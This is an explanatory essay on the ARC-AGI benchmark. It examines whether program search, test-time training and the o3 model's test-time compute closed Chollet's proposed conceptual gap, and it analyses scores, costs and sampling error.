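# Test-Time Compute on ARC-AGI: Did a Conceptual Gap Close, or Move?

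## What ARC-AGI tests, and the gap it was said to show (2019 to mid-2024)

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Each of its puzzles shows a few examples of a transformation, which the solver must apply to a new case. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same kind of puzzle, and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with interactive games. From 2020 to 2024, large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, scored at or near zero on ARC-AGI-1.

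Chollet took that failure as evidence of what can be called a conceptual gap, a missing ability that requires a new idea rather than more of the existing method. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% at an estimated cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. The money paid for test-time compute, the computing a system does while answering a question rather than during training. If more compute can close such gaps, money can bring advanced AI sooner, but it may not if they require new ideas.

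### One puzzle, worked through

ARC Prize, the contest that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched in June 2024, gives a very small example in its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. Each grid has two rows of two cells, where 0 marks an empty cell and any other digit marks a colour.

| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
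| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| New input | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The hidden rule is that the one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, so the answer is four 8s. But in all three examples the coloured cell is in the left-hand column, so the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left-hand column" fits them too. That column is empty in the new input, so this second rule gives the wrong answer. A solver therefore has to choose, from the rules that fit the examples, the one that also holds on a case they do not cover. The contests allow two attempts per puzzle, so a solver unsure between two rules can submit both results.

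ARC-AGI grids run up to 30 cells a side with ten possible colours, and a puzzle has 3.3 examples on average. The solver must work out the output grid's height and width as well as its contents, and scores only if every cell is right. Typical rules involve completing a symmetrical pattern, extending a line that rebounds off an obstacle, or counting shapes to find the most common one.

### The data sets and the human scores

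A puzzle measures adaptation only if it is new to both the solver and the solver's developer, who could otherwise work out the answer and write it into the program. Chollet calls passing such a test developer-aware generalisation. ARC-AGI divides its puzzles into public and hidden sets to enforce this requirement.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Building a system; the easier puzzles |
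| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Checking a system during development |
| Semi-private | 100, added in mid-2024 | The organisers, and companies whose models receive the puzzles through their interfaces | Testing commercial models |
| Private | 200 at first, of which contests used 100 | The organisers | Ranking contest entries |

The private set decided the contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. The semi-private set is a compromise for testing commercial models, which run on their owners' computers, so testers must send the puzzles there and accept some risk of a leak. Because the sets differ in difficulty and secrecy, their scores are not directly comparable.

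Human scores depend on who is tested and on which puzzle set. Chollet reported in 2019 that at least one of three "high-IQ" test-takers had solved each puzzle, and he wrote that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation set without training. In 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that, as far as she knew, nobody had tested this claim. The usual human benchmark at that point was 84%, from a New York University study that tested online workers on only forty puzzles, all from the easier training set.

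A later and much larger study from the same university, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,729 online workers and gave most of them five puzzles each, so roughly ten people tried each of the 800 public puzzles. Participants averaged 72.6% on the training set and 60.2% on the evaluation set with two attempts per puzzle, and 76.2% and 64.2% with three. About a quarter of the participants on the evaluation set left before finishing, so the researchers put the true three-attempt average there between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how those people would have done. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles.

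The evidence for human performance on the private set comes from two people, who scored 97% and 98% and together solved every puzzle, as the contest's organisers report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The puzzles are easy for humans in the sense that at least one person in a group of ten ordinary people can solve almost any of them, but an ordinary individual misses more than a third of the harder public ones. The contest's grand prize required 85%, well above the average worker's score in the New York study, so a machine could match typical human accuracy and still be far from winning the prize.

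### Intelligence as efficiency

The puzzles grew out of Chollet's argument that skill at a task does not imply general ability in a machine the way it does in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it excellently must have used a general ability to learn it. A developer can give a machine skill without that ability in two ways. One is to write human knowledge directly into the program, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue. The other is to supply practically unlimited training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, yet ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

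He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In words, his formula comes to this:

> intelligence = average over a range of tasks of [ value of the task × skill reached × expected ( generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ) ]

Priors are the information a system has before it starts on a task, and experience is the information it gains while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations go beyond what the learning material covered and what the developer prepared for. The expectation averages over the sequences of lessons the system might learn from. A task that the developer fully anticipated has near-zero generalisation difficulty, so it adds almost nothing to the total, however high the score. Two systems that reach the same skill on the same hard task can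 differ greatly in intelligence if one needed three examples and the other needed three million.

This formula does not include computing power. Chollet wrote that efficiency in computation, time and energy could be added, but he left them out because he thought efficiency in the use of information was a more useful guide for research at the time. Under the 2019 definition, a system that learned a rule from three examples with few priors would not be penalized for using a vast search at answer time. ARC Prize's contest rules are stricter, with limits on computing and running time. In October 2024, ARC Prize also said that brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence.

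If priors count against a system, a fair comparison between people and machines needs both to start from similar ones. Chollet tried to restrict the puzzles to what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the small stock of ideas that humans seem to have at birth or soon after. He named four groups:

- objects that hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect one another by contact;
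- actions directed at a goal;
- counting and comparing numbers up to about ten;
- elementary geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside.

The puzzles involve no language and no facts about the world.

Chollet acknowledged several weaknesses in the benchmark. He had no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle demands and no evidence that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else. He noted that a thousand puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and that psychologists had not settled what human priors are. He called his own claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative", and compared them with the 1970s hope that a computer chess champion would explain human thought.

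Others doubted the definition of intelligence itself. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to *On the Measure of Intelligence* written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary notion reduces entirely to it. This objection matters little to the later dispute, because someone who rejects the definition can still ask whether a machine adapts to puzzles it has never seen.

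### The claim about language models

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the puzzles. As language models improved, he developed a specific explanation of why they would fail. His *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* compares a language model to a database of millions of small programs and a prompt to a search query. The database is continuous, so a slightly different query retrieves a nearby program that behaves in nearly the same way.

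Chollet made the argument most fully in June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He distinguished two things that people call reasoning. A solver can recognise the type of problem and apply a stored template to the new values, or, if it has no suitable template, it must assemble a new program from pieces of old ones. He said that school mathematics questions, on which the models then scored about 95%, require only applying templates, while each ARC puzzle requires assembling a new program. On his account, a larger model stores more templates, which makes it more skilful and useful but no better at assembling new programs.

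One of Patel's objections was that the models received the grids as strings of digits, which a person would also struggle to read, so the trouble might lie in perception. Chollet answered that the grids are small and use few symbols, and that a model trained further on some of the puzzles does well on small variations of them. That performance is decent evidence that such models can process the format and represent a solution, but perception could still cause some of the errors on large, unfamiliar grids.

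Patel also described a result from Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. This is harder to explain with the fetching account, since the language was absent from the training data. Unlike an ARC solver, though, Gemini did not have to work out the rules, because the grammar book stated them.

The objection most relevant to forecasts came from people Patel called scale maximalists, who expect progress mainly from larger models. He said many of them agreed that a model must be able to adapt while it answers, but thought this would be fairly straightforward to add to a model that is already large enough. Chollet replied, "It is everything." Both sides thus agreed on what was missing but disagreed about how hard it would be to add. Whether a conceptual gap existed in 2024 depends partly on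 whether adaptation at answer time counts as a new method or as more of the existing one.

Chollet said that to change his mind, he would need to see many cases of a model adapting on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, and said that if one did, he would want to know how.

### The evidence by mid-2024

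The case for a gap rested on a few scores. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) scored 0%, GPT-4 scored near 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Over those four years, the models had become far larger and more useful, and were trained on far more data. According to ARC Prize, further training a leading model on millions of artificial ARC-style puzzles raised its score to only about 10%.

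A much cruder method had done better in 2020, when the data-science platform Kaggle hosted a contest on 100 private puzzles. The winning program solved about 20% of them. It contained 142 hand-written grid operations, such as moving or recolouring parts of a grid, and tried chains of them until it found some that turned the example inputs into the example outputs. Combining the top two entries raised the score to 31%, Mitchell reports, and nobody improved on that until 2023.

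These numbers support part of Chollet's claim. If larger models alone supplied the missing ability, four years of growth should have added more than five points, and GPT-4o should have beaten a 2020 program that involved no learning. But results varied more than the headline figures suggest. LeGris and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with minimal prompting and two attempts, solved about 21% of 150 puzzles from the public evaluation set. Its training data may have included those puzzles, and they are a different sample from the hidden ones. Still, that score is well above zero, and people averaged about 60% on the full public set.

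The comparison from GPT-3 to GPT-4o also varied only training compute. Each successive model had used more of it, but all of them wrote out their answers in much the same way, with little computing per puzzle. The Kaggle winner did nearly all its computing after it received the puzzle, so the best early result on the benchmark came from test-time compute in its simplest form. ARC Prize later estimated that basic brute-force enumeration could score up to 50%. The scores before mid-2024 give good reason to doubt that larger training runs alone would have solved the puzzles, but they don't show what language models could do with much more compute at answer time. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt began to explore that question in June 2024 by sampling thousands of programs from GPT-4o for each puzzle.

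Search also exposed a weakness in the benchmark. The 2020 winner solved a fifth of the puzzles, yet under Chollet's theory almost all the intelligence it displayed was that of the programmer who had chosen its 142 operations. Mitchell compared this with chess, where computers examine huge numbers of positions while strong human players look at few because they recognise the kind of position they are in. She argued that a solver that is better at abstraction needs less search, and said she would be disappointed if brute force turned out to be enough. On this view, interpreting a high score requires knowing how the system got it.

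Scores have since risen far past this stage. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that some reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, approached or exceeded human accuracy on ConceptARC, a related benchmark. The paper distinguishes performance from competence because a solver can produce correct grids without grasping the concepts the puzzles were meant to test.

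### Four explanations of a jump in scores

A sharp rise in ARC-AGI scores, such as the one in December 2024, can have several causes, and what else we should expect to observe depends on the cause.

**More compute alone.** On this explanation, the older models already had the necessary ability but ran on too small a budget. If so, an older model should also improve when it gets more attempts or more time per puzzle, and its score should rise smoothly with spending. There would then never have been a conceptual gap in the sense defined above, and forecasters could use budgets and the falling price of computing to estimate when similar abilities will arrive.

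Another possible explanation is that the gains came from a new method that more compute made usable. In that case, older models would score near zero at any affordable budget, while a system with the new method would beat them at equal cost and improve further with more spending. The gain should also carry over to other unfamiliar problems. Chollet's theory allows for this outcome, in which the gap was real and a new idea closed it, though perhaps an idea that was previously too expensive to run. Scores would rise with spending whether the cause was a new method or compute alone, so a curve of score against cost can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing an old model and a new one at the same budget would be more informative.

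**Training aimed at the test** means that the developer trains the system on large numbers of puzzles that resemble the hidden ones. Chollet told Patel that a system which succeeded this way would still be relying on memory. If this explains a high score, the same model without the special training should score much lower, and the trained model should do worse on unfamiliar types of puzzles that people find no harder. Some practice is legitimate, because Chollet published the training set partly so that systems could learn the Core Knowledge ideas from it. The dispute is over how much of a given score comes from training aimed at the test.

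The gap may reappear on new tasks because the system has mastered one family of puzzles while the underlying weakness remains. In that case, scores should fall back towards zero whenever designers produce a new set that untrained people can still solve. Chollet proposed in December 2024 that this cycle will end, and general intelligence will have arrived, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. A low first score on a new set is weak evidence, since designers can look for tasks that current models fail. How quickly scores recover, and whether they do so through larger budgets, new methods or targeted practice, is stronger evidence.

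More than one of these can be true of the same result. A new method might work, cost a lot, owe part of its score to training on similar puzzles, and still fail on the next set.

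## Search and training at test time before o3 (June to December 2024)

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The rise came from small teams, not from o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December. These teams used computation on each puzzle after receiving it, either to search through many candidate answers or to adjust a language model's weights to the puzzle. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in the same months, also scored higher when they used more computation per puzzle.

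### Program search with GPT-4o

Greenblatt's June 2024 method is a program search in which GPT-4o replaces the hand-written operations of the 2020 Kaggle winner. It handles one puzzle at a time:

1. GPT-4o receives the example grids and writes a Python program meant to turn each input into its output. It does this thousands of times, with some randomness, so the programs differ.
2. A computer runs every program on the examples and checks whether it reproduces the output grids exactly.
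3. GPT-4o receives the most promising failures and writes corrected versions.
4. The programs that reproduce all the examples run on the new input, and the solver submits the grids that most of them produce.

On the two-by-two puzzle worked through earlier, programs for the intended rule and for the left-hand-column rule would both pass the check, so the solver needs a way to choose between them. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) describes voting as one way the 2024 entries picked their two answers.

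With 2,048 programs per puzzle, Greenblatt's method scored 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public evaluation set. The title of his write-up has 50% in it, but the figures on ARC Prize's leaderboard are lower. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set and 9% on the public evaluation set when it wrote out an answer grid directly.

Greenblatt also measured how accuracy changed with the number of programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the relationship as log-linear, so each doubling of the number of programs adds roughly the same number of points. ARC Prize estimated that reaching 85% this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. Since 100 million is between fifteen and sixteen doublings of 2,048, the estimate implies a gain of just under three points per doubling.

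ARC Prize interpreted this curve sceptically, arguing that any brute-force search produces a similar one and that people solve the puzzles by checking a handful of possibilities rather than generating thousands. But the comparison with brute force understates GPT-4o's contribution. GPT-4o found a working program within a couple of thousand attempts for about two puzzles in five, whereas a blind enumeration would not favour sensible programs early on. The extra attempts also did not reveal the hidden answer to the solver, because it checked them only against examples that a human solver sees too.

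The method depends heavily on that check. ARC Prize noted that accuracy will keep rising with compute as long as something outside the model can recognise a right answer. ARC puzzles include such a test, but many other problems do not.

Greenblatt's result led Jeremy Berman to ask whether leading models might already have the understanding the puzzles require. His *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024) describes an evolutionary version of the search, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes programs and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. This is a refinement loop, a cycle of proposing, checking and revising a solution to a single task. Berman's method scored 53.6% on the semi-private set and 58.5% on the public evaluation set.

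### Training on the puzzle itself

Unlike program search, test-time training updates the language model's weights on the puzzle's own examples before the model answers. The solver discards the updates before the next puzzle. The main obstacle is that three examples are very little to train on.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, get round this by hiding one example at a time and training the model to predict its output from the others. A puzzle with three examples becomes three practice puzzles with known answers. The researchers make more practice puzzles by reordering the examples, flipping or rotating the grids, and swapping colours, up to 250 per original puzzle. They then train a separate adapter for each original puzzle, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, for a few steps on these practice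 puzzles.

The two-by-two puzzle shows why flipping helps. In its mirror image, every example has its coloured cell on the right, so the rule "use the colour in the left-hand column" fails, while the intended rule works on both versions. Training on both should therefore favour the intended rule. The flipped grids add no new observations, only the developers' knowledge that a puzzle remains valid when mirrored or recoloured. Chollet's 2019 definition would count that knowledge as a prior.

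On the public evaluation set, test-time training and a vote over transformed versions of each puzzle raised the score of a Llama model with eight billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%. The researchers had already trained this model on artificial ARC-style puzzles, and that training alone got it only to 18.3%. In experiments with a smaller model on 80 puzzles, removing the flips and recolourings cut the number of correct answers by 55%, and training on single input-output pairs instead of whole practice puzzles cut it by 38%. A model with three billion parameters started ahead of one with one billion, but the two had the same accuracy after test-time training.

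Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly verbal reasoning tasks, where it raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. The gain is much smaller than on ARC, but it suggests that the method can also help on tasks other than coloured-grid puzzles.

Their combined system, which added program search, scored about 62% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private set. They suggested that the semi-private puzzles differ more from the training material. They also acknowledged that Llama's original training data might have included the public puzzles, which would make the public score too high.

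The team called the ARChitects, which won first prize in the 2024 contest, added a more careful way of finding and choosing answers. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes a later version of the system. The model writes the output grid cell by cell and assigns a probability to each possible value of the next cell. A search follows every branch, abandoning it if the probability of the sequence so far falls below a threshold. For almost any running time, this search found more correct grids than random sampling.

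The same model then ranks the candidates. It calculates how probable each candidate is in several flipped, rotated and recoloured versions of the puzzle, and multiplies the results:

> score of a candidate = P(version 1) × P(version 2) × … × P(last version)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a wrong grid a probability of 0.6 in the original puzzle and 0.1 in the mirrored one, while the right grid gets 0.4 and 0.8. The wrong grid is ahead in the original, but multiplying the two probabilities gives it 0.06, against 0.32 for the right one. Franzen and colleagues prove that, by a standard measure, the error of the combined estimate is never higher than the average error of the single versions, and is lower whenever the versions disagree. The proof does not guarantee that the combined estimate beats the best single version.

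This later system solved 71.6% of the public evaluation set at about two cents per puzzle. Its developers limited their extra training data to new instances of the 400 public training puzzles, because other data sets might contain imitations of the evaluation puzzles. This makes the result better evidence of adaptation than a similar score from a model trained on every available ARC-like puzzle, though the evaluation puzzles were public.

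### The Kaggle contest and the 81% ensemble

The ARChitects' contest entry scored 53.5% on the private set. MindsAI reached 55.5% but did not publish its code, which the prize required. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes the methods behind the top-scoring entry. It reports that answering several transformed versions of a puzzle and voting on the answers raised private-set accuracy 2.6-fold, and that updating the weights on each puzzle brought a further threefold gain.

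The contest allowed each entry one P100 graphics processor for 12 hours, with no internet connection. Chollet and colleagues valued that computing at about $10. For 100 puzzles, that is roughly seven minutes and ten cents each. Entries that used commercial models competed on a separate leaderboard, with a limit of $10,000 for 500 puzzles, or $20 each. The two leading Kaggle teams therefore did better than Greenblatt's search with 1/200 of the budget per puzzle that his leaderboard allowed, although the two leaderboards used different hidden puzzles.

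This is evidence that compute alone did not produce the gains. A large language model had scored only about 10% after training on millions of ARC-style puzzles, while the winning teams scored higher with much smaller models by using a modest amount of compute differently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third benchmark, calls test-time training the breakthrough technique of the 2024 contest, the first in which deep learning systems performed strongly. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the winner of the 2025 contest built on the ARChitects' entry.

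Combining entries raised scores further. In its December 2024 announcement of o3, ARC Prize reported that "a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle solutions" could score 81% on the private set. That is between o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5% on the semi-private set, though the two sets contain different puzzles.

Ensembles gain most when their members solve different puzzles, as the 2024 methods did. Franzen and colleagues cite BARC, a system that solved 38% of the public evaluation set by writing programs, 43% by producing grids directly, and almost 57% by combining the two. Akyürek and colleagues found that BARC's grid-producing model solved only 42% of the puzzles its program-writing model solved, but 73.5% with test-time training.

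The 81% deserves some caution, however, because the announcement does not give the number of entries or explain how the ensemble chose its two answers per puzzle. If the organisers picked the combination after seeing how each entry had done on those 100 puzzles, it would probably score lower on a fresh set. Even so, the figure shows that inexpensive methods could together already solve most of the private set.

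Mitchell was surprised that these methods did so well, and a little disappointed. She had valued the benchmark because solving it was supposed to take little training on the domain, only a few examples per puzzle, and modest computing. In her view, the winning entries broke all three assumptions by training on large sets of artificial puzzles, multiplying the examples and generating many candidates. She suggested calling the outcome "the bitter lesson of ARC", after the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more data and computing beat methods that build in human knowledge. Her objection to heavy computing fits Greenblatt's search better than the Kaggle entries, which cost about ten cents a puzzle to run, but her point about training on the domain applies to all the leading Kaggle entries.

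### o1 and reasoning effort

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, and ARC Prize tested it with the same simple prompt it gave other commercial models. o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set and 21.2% on the public evaluation set, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, scored 14% and 21%. o1-preview took an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle, and Claude took 0.3. The lead on the semi-private set, four puzzles in a hundred, is too small to show much, so the first public reasoning model was at best slightly ahead of the best ordinary one on this test.

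ARC Prize interpreted o1 as a shift from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. It expected such models to improve on problems that call for familiar patterns of reasoning, but to keep struggling when they had to compose new reasoning on the spot.

The full version of o1 followed in December, with a setting for reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives its semi-private scores:

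| Reasoning effort | Score | Average tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| Medium | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| High | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Roughly tripling the number of tokens added 14.5 points, or about nine points per doubling, compared with just under three per doubling for Greenblatt's search. The two rates come from different parts of the scale, and points may get harder to gain as scores rise. Going from medium to high added only four points, which is within the noise of a 100-puzzle test.

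The trend may have continued with more compute. In *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024), the researcher Nathan Lambert reproduces a list from Mike Knoop that puts o1 Pro, a more expensive version of o1, at about 50%. Lambert cites a report that o1 Pro runs several chains of thought in parallel and returns the most common answer, which would make it another case of voting. Knoop's figure is approximate, and his list gives o1 at high effort 32% rather than 35%.

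At high effort, o1 scored below Greenblatt's search with the older GPT-4o. But Greenblatt had built a system for ARC puzzles, with a Python checker outside the model, while o1 received a plain prompt. A model that adapts without a purpose-built system is more useful for other problems, even if it scores lower on ARC. Reasoning models then improved quickly. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from mid-2025, lists the released version of o3 at 60.8% for $0.50 per task, and later models have scored much higher.

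### What more compute did for existing models

The 2024 results include three rough tests of an existing model at a larger budget per puzzle.

| Model | Direct answer | With test-time adaptation | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 43%, Greenblatt's program search | Semi-private |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 53.6%, Berman's evolutionary search | Semi-private |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, trained on ARC-style puzzles | 18.3% | 47.1%, test-time training and voting | Public evaluation |

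The Claude comparison is the least exact, because Anthropic updated the model during 2024 without changing its name and the two scores may come from different versions.

In the o3 announcement, Chollet wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He explained that he meant training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data, and the record from GPT-3 to GPT-4o supports him. His claim is much weaker if applied to compute at answer time, since GPT-4o's score rose more than eightfold without any further training. That gain is also hard to reconcile with his view that language models fetch stored templates. If GPT-4o could do only that, thousands of extra attempts at an unfamiliar puzzle should mostly have produced more of the same wrong programs.

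Chollet can answer that these results came from an approach he had recommended. He had proposed program search guided by a learned model since 2019, and in the o3 announcement he recalled describing it as the best path to general intelligence. On this view, GPT-4o supplied the knowledge, and the search around it added the missing ability to build and test new combinations. Greenblatt's success would then confirm that a language model on its own was not enough.

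That reply is fair, but it partly supports the scale maximalists, who had told Patel that adaptation would be fairly easy to add to a large enough model. Greenblatt added a form of it in the month the contest opened, using a commercial model, a Python interpreter and a method that Kaggle competitors had used in 2020. If a conceptual gap existed, an idea that was already public closed part of it. This method could not feasibly close the rest, because getting from 43% to 85% would have taken nearly 50,000 times as many programs per puzzle.

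## o3's scores in December 2024, and what they cost

ARC Prize ran o3 on ARC-AGI-1 at two budgets that OpenAI chose, and presented the results with OpenAI on 20 December 2024. The budgets differed in the number of samples, or complete attempts at each puzzle: six in the low-compute runs and 1,024 in the high-compute runs. OpenAI had trained this version, which ARC Prize later called o3-preview, on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize published these figures:

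| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 minutes |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 minutes |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

Berman's evolutionary search had reached 53.6% on the semi-private set earlier that year, and o1 scored 35% at high effort, so even the low-compute result was a large jump. The high-compute score also passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, but o3 could not win because the prize required an efficient open-source system.

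On the semi-private set, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample at both budgets. The high-compute run therefore used its extra compute to generate 171 times as many samples, not to reason longer on each one. Each puzzle took only about eleven times as long, which suggests that OpenAI ran many of the samples in parallel.

On the public set, o3 averaged about 46,000 tokens per sample at low compute and 23,000 at high compute, and ARC Prize did not explain the difference in its announcement. The semi-private runs are therefore a better basis for judging the effect of more compute.

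### Three prices for the same tokens

ARC Prize calculates cost per task by multiplying the tokens a system used by a published price and dividing by the number of puzzles. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price, and it has changed its choice twice.

ARC Prize first estimated the cost of running o3 from the price of o1. The original announcement put the low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677, or $60 per million tokens (Willison, 2024). OpenAI later priced o1-pro at ten times that rate. ARC Prize noticed that it was valuing o3 at a tenth of the price of a weaker model (Ord, 2025), and on 24 March 2025 it switched to the o1-pro price. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the estimate for the high-compute run had risen from about $3,000 a puzzle to about $30,000. On 10 December 2025 ARC Prize changed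 the price again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro.

Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each price gives these costs per puzzle:

| Price list | Per million tokens | Low compute (335,000 tokens) | High compute (57 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
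| o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | about $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize appears to have missed one row of its table in the last change. The row still gives $66,772 for the low-compute run on the public puzzles, or $167 each, which is ten times the original figure. At $80 per million tokens, the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880, or about $22 a puzzle. The uncorrected row makes o3 look six times as expensive on a public puzzle as on a semi-private one, although it used fewer tokens per public puzzle.

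Whether o3 met the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit depends on which token price is used. ARC Prize ranked o3 first on that leaderboard based on its low-compute runs, which used 144.5 million tokens. Those tokens cost about $8,700 at o1's price, which is under the limit, but $11,600 at o3-pro's and $87,000 at o1-pro's, which are over it.

All three are retail prices, which include whatever margin OpenAI added, so we can't tell from them what the runs cost OpenAI. Token counts avoid this problem, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model.

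### What 170 times the compute bought

On the semi-private set, the high-compute run used 170 times as many tokens as the low-compute run and scored 11.8 points higher. A factor of 170 is a little over two tenfold increases, so the gain per tenfold increase was about five points:

> 11.8 points ÷ log₁₀(170) = 11.8 ÷ 2.23 ≈ 5.3 points

o3 gained 1.6 points per doubling of compute, against almost three for Greenblatt's search and about nine for o1 between low and high effort. The comparison is a little unfair because o3 started from a much higher score and its remaining puzzles were presumably harder. The extra compute cut o3's wrong answers roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

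At $80 per million tokens, the additional compute cost about $453,000 and let o3 solve about twelve more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 each. The puzzles o3 solved at low compute cost about $35 each. On the public set, the same calculation gives about 35 more puzzles at roughly $22,000 each, subject to the doubt about the token counts already mentioned.

A hundred puzzles is also a small sample. If they are a random draw from a larger pool of similar puzzles, the standard error of a score is

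> √( score × (1 − score) ÷ number of puzzles )

The standard error is 4.3 points for the low-compute score and 3.3 points for the high-compute score. The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is 67% to 84% for the low-compute score and 81% to 94% for the high-compute score. The high-compute range includes the prize mark of 85%, so the test does not establish that o3 would pass that mark on another hundred puzzles of the same kind.

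The gain could be anywhere from one point to 22 if the two runs are treated as independent. That range is too wide, because o3 faced the same hundred puzzles both times, and an unusually easy batch would have raised both scores. o3 also gained 8.7 points on the 400 public puzzles, with a margin of error of about five, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More compute did raise o3's score, but the rate of five points per tenfold increase is a rough estimate, and two budgets are too few to tell whether the gains were already slowing.

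### Ord's argument about the cost axis

Charts of o1's and o3's scores put the cost per puzzle on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025) criticised this kind of chart. A straight line on it means that costs grow exponentially for steady gains in score. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres long and ending at $4,560, o3's low-compute point would sit about half a millimetre from zero.

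Ord wrote that exponential cost is what one expects from brute force. He compared o1's curve with results from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that ran a model on the same problem up to thousands of times and kept the best solution. Those curves also looked nearly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 was better than brute force, since OpenAI had taken so long to build it, but said the published data could not show how much better.

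He mainly objected that nobody had tested o3 at the same cost as o1. At low compute, o3 cost more than ten times as much as o1's low setting, and at high compute more than a thousand times as much. An older system might also have scored higher with the same budget. He argued that a real advance would produce a steeper curve of score against cost, or a higher ceiling, and that cutting costs by a constant factor is less impressive when they rise exponentially. His example of a worthwhile change was alpha-beta pruning, which game-playing programs use to halve the exponent in the cost of search. He asked companies to test old and new models at overlapping budgets and to plot brute force and human performance on the same chart.

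By the time Ord returned to the subject in April, ARC Prize had repriced o3-preview at o1-pro's rate, which moved it one whole step to the right on the cost axis. Ord now found it "barely above the o1 trend", and thought OpenAI's training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the small difference. o3-mini impressed him more, because it beat the trend with a thousandth of the compute. He estimated that o3-preview at high compute had written about 43 million words, close to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, for each puzzle, while his ten-year-old could solve one in about four minutes.

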